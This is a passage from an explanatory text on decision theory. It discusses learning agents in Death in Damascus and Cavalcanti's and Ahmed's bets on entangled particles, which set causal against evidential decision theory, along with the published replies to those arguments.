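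Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus with a reward of 10 for survival, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average. A common type of learner takes the action that currently looks best, except in a shrinking share of trials, when it acts at random. It can't settle on the even mixture, because one city always gets nearly all the probability, and it can't settle on any other policy, because no other policy is ratifiable. A softmax learner, which gives better-looking actions higher probabilities and gradually becomes less random, can do better. In simulations of a version with a consolation reward of 5 for dying in Aleppo, it reliably learned the best policy (going to Aleppo two thirds of the time) if its randomness declined slowly enough.

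Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which softmax learners almost surely never settle. The only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, but the rewards push the learner away when it gets close. They suspect that the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent copies the agent's probabilities, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. They have simulations but no proof. The only ratifiable policy is again the even mixture, which averages −3, whereas an agent that always played rock would always draw and score 0, the best possible average. The learner abandons rock because paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock.

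### Betting on entangled particles

In the problems with quantum coins, the coin protected the agent because the predictor had access to nothing correlated with how the coin would land. Cavalcanti describes a bet in which whether CDT and EDT disagree depends on how quantum randomness is explained.

Alice in Amsterdam and Charlie in Brisbane each have a long row of sealed boxes, numbered so that each of hers has a partner among his. Every box has a red and a green button. Pressing one releases a marble of that colour marked +1 or −1, and the other button then stops working. A host multiplies the marks for each pair of boxes and averages the products for each combination of colours. He then computes

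F = (red, red) + (red, green) + (green, red) − (green, green).

Alice may decline to play and take $1,000. If she plays, she gets $1,000,000 if F is above 2.8 and nothing otherwise.

Suppose each box already contains a red and a green marble with fixed marks. Write a and a′ for the red and green marks in Alice's box, and b and b′ for those in Charlie's. The pair then contributes

ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′).

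One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2. If the button choices are independent of the marks, F can't average more than 2. But entangled particles can replace the boxes in a laboratory, and quantum mechanics then allows the average to reach 2√2, about 2.83, and nearly everyone who plays wins.

An EDT agent therefore plays. A CDT agent's choice depends on how she explains the correlations. If distant measurements influence each other, as in Bohmian mechanics, or if choices can influence the past, she should play too. Under superdeterminism, a common cause in the past fixed both the marks and her button presses. Her presses are then evidence about the marks but can't affect them, just as one-boxing is evidence about a box already filled. She ignores that evidence, expects F to be at most 2, and takes the $1,000. Cavalcanti thinks the same follows if the correlations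 have no cause.

Few physicists believe in superdeterminism, but Cavalcanti argues that any credence above zero is enough. If Alice gives probability ε to accounts of this kind, her causal expectation for F is at most 2ε + 2√2(1 − ε). This is less than 2√2, so the host can set the winning score between the two. Playing more rounds won't change her credences, because all the accounts predict the same results. A referee objected that people ignore absurd possibilities, such as that drinking a cup of tea will destroy the universe. Cavalcanti answers that not drinking the tea might also destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out, and that there are better reasons to take superdeterminism seriously.

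The argument for small credences needs correcting, because Alice's prize depends on whether F exceeds 2.8, not on its expected value. At ε = 5%, the causal expectation of F is about 2.79, just below the winning score. But whichever account is true applies to all the boxes at once, so CDT gives her a 95% chance of winning. That chance is worth $950,000, so she plays unless the host offers more than that for not playing. At $960,000 she declines and gives up about $40,000, because under quantum mechanics she was almost certain to win $1,000,000. CDT and EDT still conflict, but the cost to her is less than ε × $1,000,000, which is less than a dollar if her credence in superdeterminism is one in a million.

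In *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton (2014) make a similar argument for three of eight possible explanations of the correlations. They concede that no version of the many-worlds interpretation produces the conflict.

Ahmed's own bet uses two detectors with three settings each. The detectors always agree when they are on the same setting, and they agree a quarter of the time when they are on different settings. The agent picks two different settings, then bets on "same" for a prize of $2 or "different" for a prize of $1. The quantum probabilities make "same" worth $0.50 and "different" worth $0.75. But if each setting had one of two readings fixed in advance, at least two of the three settings would share a reading, so some pair would agree with probability at least one third. Betting "same" on that pair would be worth at least $0.67, and betting "different"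 would be worth at most $0.67. Ahmed argues that CDT commits an agent to this kind of reasoning, and so to betting "same", which is the worse bet.

In *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, Schwarz replies that the physicist John Bell refuted these assumptions about chance in 1964 and that CDT doesn't need them. An agent who uses the quantum chances bets on "different". Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017), in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, agree. They say that "causal" in CDT stands for any lawlike dependence in nature, including correlations that have no cause. They also say that most of their reply applies to Cavalcanti.

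This reply works well if the correlations have no cause, since CDT would be a strange theory if its agents could not use the best-tested probabilities in physics. The reply works less well for superdeterminism, where a common cause produces the lawlike correlation between Alice's choice and the marks. If a CDT agent may use that correlation, it is hard to see why she may not also use the correlation between her choice and a good predictor's forecast. A committed two-boxer can instead accept Cavalcanti's conclusion and say that this game, like Newcomb's problem, rewards irrational choices. Two CDT agents who agree about every possible measurement could then demand different prices to stay out of the game, because one of them takes superdeterminism more seriously.
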